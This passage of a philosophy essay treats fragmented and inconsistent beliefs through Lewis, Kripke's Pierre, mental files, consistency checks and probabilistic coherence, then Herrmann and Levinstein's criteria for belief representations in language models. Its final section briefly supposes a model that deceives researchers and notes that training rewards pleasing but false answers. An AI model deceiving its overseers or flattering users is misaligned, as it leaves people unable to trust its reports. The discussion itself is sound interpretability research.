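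A holist could reply that she starts from remarks and behaviour that no consistent interpretation fits, not from inconsistent beliefs, so she doesn't presuppose any particular contents. That is a fair reply, but if she concludes that the person has no determinate beliefs at all, she can't also say that the person's beliefs contradict each other.

### A dilemma about meaning inside fragments

If the content of a belief depended only on other beliefs in the same fragment, confusion elsewhere could not affect it. But two fragments that seem to disagree might then mean different things and not contradict each other. If fragments instead share their meanings, something outside each fragment must help to fix the content of its beliefs.

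Lewis's case shows a problem with letting each fragment fix its own meanings. The street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest. If we interpret each of his fragments separately and as charitably as possible, "east–west" means northeast–southwest in one and "north–south" means northeast–southwest in the other, so all three of his beliefs are true. But Lewis later decided that he had been wrong about Princeton, whereas on this interpretation he had only been using the compass words oddly. Strong holism had a similar difficulty with changes of mind.

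Sharing meanings between fragments avoids this. It seems obvious that the chemist John Dalton wrongly believed that atoms are indivisible, although he understood atoms very differently from a modern physicist. Verdejo argues in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription* that theories which distinguish concepts by how individuals understand them can't correctly account for Dalton's belief, and that concepts have their source in thoughts that people can share publicly. If Dalton and a physicist can disagree about atoms, two fragments of one person can presumably disagree about a railroad. We then have to give up the idea that a fragment alone fixes its contents, which seems a small loss. A more serious problem is that shared meanings sometimes produce a contradiction where there doesn't seem to be one.

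### Pierre and London

In 1979 the philosopher Saul Kripke told a story about a Frenchman called Pierre. Pierre speaks only French, and from what he has heard about a famous distant city, he says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from neighbours who know no French, and comes to say "London is not pretty". He doesn't withdraw what he said in French, because he assumes that Londres is a different city.

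Kripke interprets Pierre using two principles that we ordinarily take for granted. One is that if a normal speaker sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection, he believes what it expresses. The other is that a translation of a true sentence is true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and believes that London is not pretty. Even if Pierre were a leading logician, he couldn't discover by reasoning that one of these beliefs is false, because, as Kripke puts it, he "lacks information, not logical acumen".

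Denying that Pierre has one of the beliefs doesn't help. He still repeats everything he ever said in French, and insists that he hasn't changed his mind. To show that he also has the belief he expresses in English, Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's memories of France and French. Pierre would then be exactly like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. But a shock that only destroys memories can't give anyone a new belief, so he must have had this one already. Denying him both beliefs raises both difficulties.

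Kripke offers no solution to the puzzle. He distinguishes Pierre's case, in which every description of his beliefs seems wrong, from cases like that of Ben, whose remarks about his party fitted several interpretations equally well.

According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, one popular response is that people sometimes do hold contradictory beliefs. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Pierre can't find his mistake by thinking about his beliefs together, as Lewis could have done with his three. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues instead that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre. But then it is hard to see why we are justified in saying that Marie, who has never left France, believes that London is pretty, since she says the same words Pierre once did and might also move to London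 one day.

A more promising response is that Pierre's two beliefs don't conflict. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, argues that we cannot charitably attribute a blatant contradiction to a logically acute man, so Pierre's "London" beliefs and his "Londres" beliefs must differ in content. Even if he said "London is magnificent" and "Londres est magnifique", he would be expressing two different beliefs. Bilgrami accepts that "Londres" translates "London" in the public languages, but he thinks Pierre's ignorance makes his use of the names idiosyncratic.

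A variation of Kripke's Pierre case supports this. Pierre says in French only that if New York is pretty, London is too. Later he says in English that London is not pretty. It seems to follow that New York is not pretty, but Pierre can't draw that conclusion, and it would be a fallacy if he did.

If Bilgrami is right, Pierre's beliefs that Londres is pretty and that London is not can both be true. He will have to change his mind when someone tells him that Londres is London, because he will then have a third belief that can't be true together with the other two. Lewis already had all three of his inconsistent beliefs about Princeton, so charity gives us no similar reason to think that he meant two different things by "north".

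Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, also argues that Pierre's beliefs are consistent, because there is a possible world where they are all true. In that world, people make Bristol beautiful and rename it in honour of a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres", and this is the city that Pierre hears about. London decays into slums, and nobody mentions it to him until he ends up there. If Pierre were told that this was the real world, nothing would surprise him, except perhaps that he had been right about everything.

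But London is ugly in that world, so "London is pretty" is false there, and one might object that the world doesn't fit Pierre's beliefs. Lewis replies that it depends on what we use content to describe. If we are describing only Pierre's state of mind, the world fits. If we are also describing how his state of mind is related to the real London, perhaps it doesn't, but then we have no reason to expect a logician to notice the contradiction, because it depends partly on facts outside his head. This seems to me the best account of why Pierre is puzzling. His beliefs can't both be true of the actual city, yet he hasn't reasoned badly.

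### What could link two fragments

On the second of Lewis's descriptions, Pierre's beliefs conflict because both are about London. Similarly, we might say that two fragments contradict each other when they contain incompatible beliefs about the same thing, however differently it is represented in each.

Fodor and Lepore think that anyone who divides content into what a belief is about and how the believer conceives of it has to explain what keeps the two together. They ask what would prevent someone from having a belief that worked in reasoning like "4 is a prime number" but was true if and only if water is wet. Bilgrami answers that reference depends partly on the believer. A word has its usual reference only if the speaker intends to use it as her community does and can use it correctly in a fair number of inferences. A man who says he has arthritis in his thigh is mistaken, because arthritis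 affects only the joints. But he can still be talking about arthritis if he knows that it is a painful disease that mostly afflicts older people. If he thought arthritis was a bunch of bullets, we would have no evidence that he was even trying to refer to what other people call "arthritis".

Shared reference can't be the whole explanation. In an example from Lewis, Pierre hears in France that Père Noël brings presents to all the children, and in England that Father Christmas brings them only to the good ones. He concludes that good children get double shares. This seems to be the same kind of mistake as the one he makes about London, but Père Noël doesn't exist, so the two beliefs can't both refer to him.

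Another possibility is that some beliefs belong to both fragments and fix the meanings of their words. Lewis's belief that the street and the railroad were parallel was in both of his fragments. It could help to show that he had the same street and railroad in mind, but it couldn't fix the meaning of "north", because the two lines would still be parallel if "north" meant east in one fragment. A shared belief that the sun sets in the west would do more to fix that meaning.

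But a belief belongs to both fragments only if its words mean the same in both, and the anchor was supposed to guarantee that they do. Kripke's example of Pierre shows how this can fail. Pierre might believe, under each name, that the city is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace, yet not conclude that there is only one such city. He learned "Angleterre" and "le Palais de Buckingham" separately from their English equivalents, so he might suppose that there are two countries and two palaces. Adding more shared beliefs only moves the problem to the words in those beliefs. A molecularist who puts the same few central beliefs in every fragment has this problem too. At some point the link has to be something other than a belief. In Lewis's case it could have been perception, since he would have seen the same sun set whichever fragment he was using.

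Some philosophers appeal instead to mental files, which are stores of information that a person's mind treats as being about one thing. Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, argues that files and fragments have different but complementary roles, and that a model of belief should include both. Pierre and Lewis illustrate why we might want both. Pierre can think about Londres and London at the same time, and will say that one is prettier than the other. He doesn't see a conflict because he keeps the information in two files. Lewis knew he was thinking about a single railroad, but he didn't bring his beliefs about it together. We could describe him as having one file whose contents were split between two fragments. Two fragments would then contradict each other when they held incompatible information in the same file.

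It is hard to say how many files someone has. In another of Kripke's examples, Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist. Later he hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski, and because he doubts that politicians are musical, he wrongly concludes that they were two different men. We could say that Peter has two mental labels, Paderewski₁ and Paderewski₂. Fodor makes a similar proposal, and Bilgrami objects that our only reason for positing two labels is that Peter reasons as though there were two men. If we count files in the same way, their number can't explain his reasoning.

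Murez acknowledges that both files and fragments risk being "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Files, like fragments, are more useful if they predict something new. For example, they could predict that if Peter learns that the statesman was left-handed, he won't expect the pianist to have been left-handed too.

### One word with two readings

Pierre has two names for one city. Much more often, one word stands for two things, which can make compatible claims look contradictory. Lewis discusses this kind of ambiguity in the 1982 paper where he describes his beliefs about Princeton. "Fred went to the bank" can be true if "bank" means the side of a river and false if it means a place that keeps money. Someone who says that Fred went to the bank, and later that he didn't, may therefore be right both times.

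Ambiguity can even produce what looks like the argument that a contradiction implies everything. Suppose Fred spent the afternoon by the river and did no financial business. He went to the bank in the sense of the riverside, so either he went to the bank or Princeton is in France. But he didn't go to the bank in the financial sense, so it seems to follow that Princeton is in France. This is a fallacy of equivocation, because "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

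The usual remedy is to remove all ambiguity before reasoning. Lewis imagines a pessimist who objects that this is impossible, because vagueness and other kinds of unclarity are everywhere and we have no perfectly clear language in which to remove them. He replies that for simple arguments like this one, we only need to remove enough ambiguity that each sentence is either true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them. He has no firm view on whether we can always remove that much.

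Equivocation differs from conflict between fragments in what happens when we join the two claims with "and". A single sentence can use a word in two senses, as in Lewis's example "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank." So "Fred went to the bank and Fred didn't go to the bank" can be true if "bank" means something different in each half. But if one consistent fragment implies a claim and another implies its negation, neither fragment implies the conjunction of the two.

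| | The claim | Its negation | The two joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting fragments | true in one fragment | true in the other | true in neither |
| One ambiguous word | true on one reading | true on another reading | true on a mixed reading |

### Putting the answers side by side

This suggests a practical test. We get each answer in the conditions in which the person usually gives it. Then we repeat both answers to her in her own words and ask whether both can be true, and why. If she sees a conflict and gives up one answer, she probably meant the same thing by her words both times. If she keeps both and can say how their meanings differ, she was probably equivocating. Sommer and Lombrozo did something similar when they showed people their own earlier answers about whales and ducks.

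We can also ask her to draw a conclusion, as in Kripke's example about New York. If she accepts one premise in each condition but won't combine them even when she has both in front of her, she may not take them to be about the same thing.

Neither version of the test works for Pierre. He will say that both of his answers can be true because Londres and London are different cities. Peter will explain, just as sincerely, that he was talking about two different men called Paderewski. Both are wrong, but we can learn this only by checking how many cities or pianists there are. If we told Pierre that Londres is London and asked him again, he would see a conflict. But we would have given him a new belief, and Bilgrami could say that his old beliefs conflict only when combined with it.

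People can also be wrong about their own thoughts. Bilgrami mentions that self-deception or inattention might keep someone from knowing what she believes. Someone caught in a contradiction may prefer to say that she meant something else. That may partly explain why so many of Sommer and Lombrozo's participants blamed the question even in sets like the one about whales. It would help to ask people what they mean by the important words before they see that their answers conflict.

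The test can also indicate a contradiction where there isn't one, because repeating an answer somewhere else can change what its words mean. In Britain the first floor is one flight up, while in America it is usually at street level. Imagine a woman who grew up in both countries and learned each usage without noticing the difference. In Boston she says that the first floor is at street level, and in Leeds she says that it isn't. If we read both answers back to her in Boston, she will understand both in the American way and withdraw what she said in Leeds, although it was true. It would be better to ask her, in each city, to point to the first floor.

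## What local checks show about the consistency of the whole

Comparing two answers can reveal a conflict between them, but comparing Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton two at a time would not have revealed their inconsistency. To be certain that a set of beliefs is consistent, we would have to consider the whole set at once. Nobody can do that for everything a person believes, so we have to rely on small checks, and what we can learn from them depends on how the beliefs overlap.

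### The cost of a complete check

A truth table is the most direct way to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Each row assigns true or false to every basic sentence, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Each new basic sentence doubles the number of rows, so *n* basic sentences need $2^n$ rows.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined an ideal computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, which is about $3\times10^{23}$ rows a second. If it had started at the big bang, which he put 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than $2\times10^{41}$ rows by now. That is enough to finish a table for 137 sentences but not one for 138, which has about $3.5\times10^{41}$ rows. The current estimate of 13.8 billion years cuts the time by almost a third but lowers the limit only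 to 136 sentences, because removing one sentence halves the number of rows.

Cherniak was criticising the strict version of charity, which requires an interpreter to treat people as perfectly consistent. If his computer couldn't check 138 beliefs, people can't be checking all of theirs. Truth tables also cover only the simplest part of logic. Cherniak points out that once sentences contain "all" and "some", Alonzo Church's theorem of the 1930s implies that no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

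A truth table is a clumsy method, though, and there might be a better one. Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. They call the problems that a fast method can solve P, and those where a fast method can check a proposed solution NP. *Accepted proofs* (2023) gives the example of factoring. Nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a large number, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Similarly, we can quickly confirm that a given row of the truth table makes all the beliefs true, but finding such a row may take a long time.

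Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this search, the satisfiability problem, is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, this is still a conjecture. If the conjecture is true, no alternative to truth tables will make every large set of beliefs quick to check.

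But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Existing programs often test many thousands of sentences for consistency in seconds, because the sentences people actually write tend to be short and loosely connected. A laptop could probably check 138 ordinary beliefs before Cherniak's computer had completed any significant part of its truth table. His estimate therefore rules out checking 138 beliefs by truth table, but not by faster methods.

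For people, the greater obstacle is that we can't list all our beliefs, as Cherniak (1983) argues in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*. He also argues that we can compare only the beliefs we have in mind at one time. Psychologists commonly estimate that short-term memory holds about six items. Cherniak describes a man called Smith who lights a match to see whether a gasoline tank is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline and that the match is burning. But he has stored the first belief with ways of starting fires and the second with ways of getting light, so he doesn't connect them.

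Comparing beliefs two at a time would also take too long. Cherniak roughly estimates that one mind holds 2.3 million words, facts, memories and goals. These form about 2.6 trillion pairs, and checking one pair a second would take over 80,000 years.

### Three guests who have quarrelled

Even someone who had the time to compare every pair could miss an inconsistency. Suppose Ben, whose party was on either the 13th or the 14th, has invited Ana, Bruno and Carla, who have all quarrelled with one another. He thinks each of them has an even chance of coming. For any two of them, he is 80 per cent confident that exactly one will come. His opinion about Ana and Bruno is then:

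| | Bruno comes | Bruno stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Ana comes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ana stays away | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The four numbers add up to 1, so this table is consistent. He has the same table for Bruno and Carla, and for Ana and Carla. Any two of the tables also give the guest they share the same probability, 0.5.

A joint distribution would assign a probability to each of the eight possible combinations of guests, in such a way that all three tables followed from it by addition. No joint distribution does this. There are three guests and each has only two options, so at least two of them must do the same thing. If all three do the same, no pair is split. Otherwise one guest is the odd one out and exactly two pairs are split. The number of split pairs is therefore never more than two, and neither is its average. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the answers to whether each guest comes. The average is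 the sum of the three probabilities of disagreement, so

$$P(A\neq B)+P(B\neq C)+P(A\neq C)=2\,P(\text{not all the same})\le 2.$$

Ben's three probabilities add up to 2.4.

Ben's three probabilities would have been consistent at two thirds each, because a joint distribution could then give a probability of one sixth to each of the six combinations with an odd one out. So he is slightly too confident about the three pairs taken together, though none of his opinions is unreasonable on its own.

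It could still cost him money. Suppose a bookmaker offers him a bet on each of the three pairs, which pays £1 if exactly one of the two people comes. Ben thinks 80p is a fair price for each bet. If he buys all three, he pays £2.40 and gets back at most £2, whoever turns up. If he buys only two, he pays £1.60 and may well get £2. He might never notice the problem if he thinks about each pair on a different occasion, as people with several rows in their access tables do.

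Larger checks can fail in the same way. Suppose 101 people are sitting round a table, each in a red or a blue shirt, and someone believes of every two neighbours that their shirts are different colours. Her 101 beliefs can't all be true, because two colours can't alternate all the way round a table with an odd number of people. But any 100 of them can be true together, because the two neighbours in the omitted belief can wear the same colour while the colours alternate round the rest of the table. A check of 100 beliefs at a time would therefore find no inconsistency.

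The preface paradox also involved a large set that becomes consistent when we drop any single belief, but there one belief was about all the others. Here each belief is about two people, so none of them stands out as the one to question. The example is a simple case of a principle that Grigori Tseitin used in 1968. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) explain in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* that Tseitin showed how to build, for any number k, a set of sentences in which any k can be true together but the whole set cannot. They compare such cases to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that seems to climb at every step yet returns to where it began.

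With any number of questions from three up, a person's probabilities can pass every local check and still be inconsistent as a whole. The person can have probabilities for every group that leaves out at least one question, and these can agree wherever the groups overlap, even though no joint distribution for all the questions matches them. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) describes this as a pivotal step in the proof of a theorem by Nikolai Vorob'ev, which specifies when local checks are enough to guarantee a joint distribution.

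### When the overlaps form a tree

Ben's trouble comes from a loop, in which Ana's table leads to Bruno's, Bruno's to Carla's, and Carla's back to Ana's. Suppose he had no opinion about Ana and Carla together. We could then build a joint distribution from his other two tables. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the answers for Ana, Bruno and Carla, it is

$$P(x,y,z)=\frac{P(x,y)\,P(y,z)}{P(y)},$$

and it is 0 wherever $P(y)=0$. To check that it gives back Ben's opinion about Ana and Bruno, we add up the values for the two possible answers about Carla. The terms $P(y,z)$ sum to $P(y)$, which cancels with the denominator and leaves $P(x,y)$. The same reasoning recovers the table for Bruno and Carla. This works only because the two tables agree about Bruno, since otherwise there would be no single $P(y)$ to divide by.

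For example, the probability that Ana and Carla come and Bruno stays away is $0.4\times0.4/0.5=0.32$. The distribution as a whole also gives a probability of 0.32 that exactly one of Ana and Carla will come. Other distributions fit both tables too, and they put that probability anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The formula gives the distribution in which Ana's decision and Carla's are independent once we know what Bruno does. Atserias and Kolaitis show that this distribution has the highest entropy, which means roughly that it adds the least information to the tables. Ben's figure for the probability that exactly one of Ana and Carla will come is 0.8, twice the highest value that the other two tables allow.

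We can extend the method one guest at a time. If Ben also has an opinion about Carla and Dmitri, we multiply by that table and divide by the probability for Carla. This works for any tree, which is a set of links without loops. *Uniform Inference for Kernel Density Estimators with Dyadic Data* (2022) proves this by removing a question at the end of a branch, assuming the result for the rest, and then putting the question back. A tree with 1,000 questions has 999 links, so someone whose opinions form such a tree needs only 999 tables that agree with their neighbours, and never has to consider all $2^{1000}$ combinations.

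The same idea applies to groups of more than two questions, but we need a more careful definition of a loop. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) uses a procedure called Graham reduction, in which we repeatedly cross out any question that appears in only one group and any group that lies inside another. The groups are acyclic if this removes everything. With the groups {Ana, Bruno} and {Bruno, Carla}, we can cross out Ana, then the first group, because only Bruno is left in it and he is also in the second, and then the rest. If we add {Ana, Carla}, we can't cross anything out, because every guest is in two groups and no group is inside another.

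Vorob'ev proved in 1962 that if the groups are acyclic, any probabilities for them that agree on their overlaps come from a joint distribution. He also proved that for any groups with a loop, some probabilities agree on the overlaps but have no joint distribution. Catriel Beeri, Ronald Fagin, David Maier and Mihalis Yannakakis proved a matching result for databases in 1983, apparently without knowing of his work. They asked whether several tables could all have come from one large table by leaving out columns. If the sets of columns are acyclic, the tables could have done so whenever every two of them have the same entries in the columns they share, but otherwise this agreement may not be enough. Raising each 0.8 in Ben's opinions to 1 gives an example. Each table then lists two possibilities, that only the first of its two guests comes or that only the second does, and no choice of which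 of the three guests come fits every table.

Samson Abramsky and Adam Brandenburger reached the same problem from physics in 2011. They used sheaf theory, which studies whether information about overlapping regions fits together into information about the whole. Their regions are sets of measurements that physicists can make together. Quantum mechanics predicts results for such sets that agree on every overlap but have no joint distribution. Bell's theorem gives an example with probabilities, and Hardy's paradox gives one that uses only which results are possible. In these terms, Vorob'ev's theorem identifies the arrangements of measurements for which this can't happen. Rui Soares Barbosa used the sheaf framework to prove part of a common generalisation that covers both probabilities and database tables, and Atserias and Kolaitis proved a full one with a different kind of algebra.

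Few people's beliefs will form a tree, because among almost any three related topics, each bears on the other two. A loop makes a hidden inconsistency possible but doesn't guarantee one. If Ben had been 60 per cent confident about each pair, his beliefs would have been consistent despite the loop. A loop also shows where a larger check would help. If we ask Ben about all three guests together, that group contains every pair and the loop disappears. For a ring of four questions, it is enough to draw one diagonal and check the two triangles it creates. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) proves Vorob'ev's result for all graphs that we can take apart in this way.

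Lewis's two fragments contradict each other about the railroad, which both cover. They therefore fail an easier test than Ben's opinions do, since Ben's three tables are consistent wherever they overlap.

### Chains of obvious steps

In logic, meeting several small requirements sometimes means meeting a larger one that we didn't want to impose. Elga and Rayo say that a person's credences (her degrees of confidence) respect an entailment from one sentence to another if she is at least as confident of the second as of the first. Someone who understands "and" would be irrational to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. We might therefore expect a rational person to respect every obvious entailment, but not those that take a logician hours to find.

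No single set of credences can meet this expectation. Let $A_1,\dots,A_n$ be a chain of sentences in which each obviously entails the next, and let $q$ be a credence function that respects every step. Then

$$q(A_1)\le q(A_2)\le\dots\le q(A_n),$$

so $q(A_1)\le q(A_n)$. The function also respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, however long the chain is. Many proofs consist of obvious steps that lead to a conclusion nobody would have called obvious.

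Suppose a student is 90 per cent confident in a conjunction of axioms and 20 per cent confident in a theorem that follows from it in 1,000 obvious steps. If she has a single credence function, her credence has to fall somewhere along the chain. It could fall by only 0.0007 at each step, but that doesn't describe what she does. When she looks at a step, she accepts that the second sentence follows from the first, rather than thinking it very slightly less likely.

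This is Elga and Rayo's reason for giving people who aren't logically perfect more than one credence function. The student respects each step in the conditions where she has its two sentences in mind, but there may be no condition in which she respects them all. Their example is Gottlob Frege just before he got the letter in which Bertrand Russell told him that his system of mathematics was inconsistent. Frege understood the system as well as anyone could. Every obvious consequence of his axioms was available to him in some condition, but the one that mattered was available only when he had the right instance of an axiom in mind, and he didn't have it in mind until he read Russell's letter. Elga and Rayo also mention the alternative of keeping one credence function and limiting how it may change as someone thinks.

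If a student accepts every step of a proof when we show her the steps one at a time, we can't conclude that she accepts the theorem. That would follow if all her answers came from a single credence function, but we can't assume that they did. Cherniak's example is Jones, who proves at different stages of a long derivation that *a* = *b* and that *b* = *c*. He would assent to either if asked, yet he wonders whether *a* = *c* and can't find out.

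### What a clean sample shows

When we can't check everything, we can check a random sample. Suppose we have a list of someone's beliefs, choose 300 pairs from it at random, and find that no pair is contradictory. If the true rate of contradictory pairs were *r*, the probability of such a clean sample would be $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$r=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099.$$

So we can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of the pairs are contradictory. This means that if the rate were any higher, fewer than one sample in twenty would be free of contradictions. The result assumes that we recognise every contradiction we see. If we miss half of them, the limit rises to about 2 per cent.

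A list of 1,000 beliefs contains 499,500 pairs. If one per cent of them were contradictory, which the sample allows, the list would contain almost 5,000 contradictions. The beliefs in most pairs will also be unrelated. A belief about salmon can hardly contradict one about railroads, so a person could be badly confused about every subject she has views on and still have a low rate of contradictory pairs. We would learn more from 300 pairs if each paired beliefs about the same subject, although the result would then apply only to pairs of that kind.

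A sample of pairs can't show whether larger sets are consistent. Every pair of beliefs about the ring of 101 shirts is consistent, so a sample of any size would reveal no inconsistency. We could sample groups of three instead, but 1,000 beliefs form 166,167,000 such groups. If exactly one group were inconsistent, as Lewis's three beliefs were, a random sample of 300 groups would have about one chance in 550,000 of including it.

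### Whether Ben has an opinion about any pair

A holist might say that if Ben's opinions have no joint distribution, he never really had them. On her view, his confidence about Ana and Bruno is one aspect of a single state that covers everything he has a view on. No such state fits all three of his tables. The closest states keep two tables and lower the figure in the third to 0.4 or less. There are three equally good ways to do this, each changing a different table, so none of his three pair opinions is part of all of them. She would conclude that there is no fact about how confident he is about any pair.

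This would follow if we had to describe Ben with one probability function, but his opinion about each pair explains what he does when he is thinking about that pair. He will pay 80p for the bet on Ana and Bruno, and he will seat Bruno and Carla at the same small table because he expects only one of them. The three repaired versions of Ben compete only if we insist on making his opinions consistent, and in each of them he would refuse a bet that he in fact accepts. The holist's own argument also relies on his actual figures, because their sum of 2.4 rules out a joint distribution. Similarly, physicists do not take Bell's theorem to show that the frequencies they observe for each set of measurements are unreal.

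She might answer that Ben must mean different things by "Bruno" when he thinks about Ana and when he thinks about Carla. This does make him coherent. If there are two Brunos, his opinions link the first Bruno to Ana, Ana to Carla, and Carla to the second Bruno. That is a tree, so a joint distribution exists. But we can work out what else it would commit him to. When both Brunos do the same thing, at most two of his three pairs can be split, and when they do different things, all three can be. If $d$ is the probability that exactly one of the Brunos comes, then

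$$2.4\le 2(1-d)+3d=2+d,$$

so *d* is at least 0.4. Ben would have to be at least 40 per cent confident that one Bruno will turn up without the other. If he has put out one chair for Bruno and would be baffled by the suggestion that he might need two, he means the same person throughout.

Ben's opinions about the pairs can't give him an opinion about all three guests. The formula puts the probability that one of them will be the odd one out at half of 2.4, or 120 per cent. Unless he has thought about that question separately, nothing yet determines how confident he is of the answer. To reach a coherent view, he will have to change his mind about at least one of the pairs.

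## What counts as a belief in a language model, and whose belief it is

Ben's willingness to pay 80p for each bet was good evidence of how confident he was about his guests. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that we can't test a language model this way, because it can't receive the money and may not care about winning it.

With people, the right payment even gives them a reason to be honest. Suppose we ask Ana how likely rain is, and promise her $1-(1-x)^2$ pounds if it rains and $1-x^2$ pounds if it doesn't, where $x$ is the probability she announces. If she really gives rain a probability of $p$, she expects to receive

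$$p\left[1-(1-x)^2\right]+(1-p)\left(1-x^2\right)=1-p(1-p)-(x-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $x=p$. She does best by telling us what she thinks. A model that outputs "70 per cent" has no such incentive, so we need some other reason to think that the number reflects a belief.

### From a prompt to a stated belief

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then adjusts each vector. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" should be likely and "banana" very unlikely. Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs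 the model again.

Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train a language model. Developers first adjust the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, until it is good at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions. They then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

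Neither pretraining nor the later training ensures that a model believes what it says. A base model given the first page of a flat-earth pamphlet should produce a second page that also argues the earth is flat. The later training rewards answers that people like, which are sometimes false.

Some sceptics go further and say that a model can't know anything, because all it does is predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, the error of treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point by comparison with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants rather than for being right, yet we have true beliefs about many things. Similarly, representing where New Orleans is may help a system predict text about the city.

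### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look for beliefs inside the model by testing whether it internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to work out its output. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers, but not the sentence itself, and classifies the sentence as true or false. They would count what a probe finds as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

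Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this requirement with the principle of charity. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining, not sentences about monetary policy. But many other properties correlate with truth on easy questions, such as being widely believed or being easy to check online, and a probe may have found one of those instead of truth.

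Something like this happened with Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes, which seemed to detect truth very well. Their test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance.

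Later work suggests one way this could happen. According to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), Bürger and colleagues found that models track truth along two directions in the space of internal vectors. One direction tracks truth for all sentences, and the other also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Suppose that each direction gives a score of +1 or −1, that the second score flips when a sentence is negated, and that a probe adds the two scores.

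| Sentence | True? | General direction | Direction that flips with negation | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Penguins can fly | no | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | no | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Penguins cannot fly | yes | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The two directions always agree on affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those can't distinguish them. On negated sentences the directions cancel, and the probe's output is no better than a guess. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Herrmann and Levinstein also trained probes on some negated sentences, and those probes still did badly.

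Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be logically consistent "or near enough" and, if they come in degrees, the degrees to roughly obey the laws of probability. It also requires the same result for different phrasings of a sentence, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and".

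Herrmann and Levinstein think that a representation is more belief-like the more coherent it is, other things being equal. They don't set a minimum level of coherence, and people aren't perfectly coherent either. We can apply this criterion without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone can't identify beliefs, though, because "true in a particular other possible world" is also a perfectly coherent property.

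Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly so that we can understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way, which is more than determinate content requires. Suppose a probe showed that a model marks all three of Lewis's claims about Princeton as true, however we phrase them, and marks their negations as false. The model would be inconsistent, but we would know exactly what it was inconsistent about. It would be much worse if the model marked "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than seven" as false, because we would then have no stable claim to attribute to it. A single coherence score could be the same in both cases.

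Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is largely for our convenience. If a model kept track of truth piecemeal, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. As some weak evidence that models do this, they mention that Marks and Tegmark found cases where the direction that separates true from false seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

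The last criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation to produce its output. In one imaginary test, a prompt says that it is raining and offers the model an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. The model picks the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards "false". If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using that information. The test works here because we know what a good answer looks like. It is harder to apply to a model that may be deceiving us, since true beliefs would help it to deceive.

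### Testing all four

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria to models of the standard kind described above. They trained linear probes, with controls, on two kinds of internal signal. One was the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The other came from single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If $h$ is the vector a linear probe receives, its verdict depends on a score

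$$s(h)=w\cdot h+b,$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the number $b$. The same direction allows an experiment. Researchers can add a multiple of $w$ to the model's own vectors while it is running, which is called steering, and see whether its output changes.

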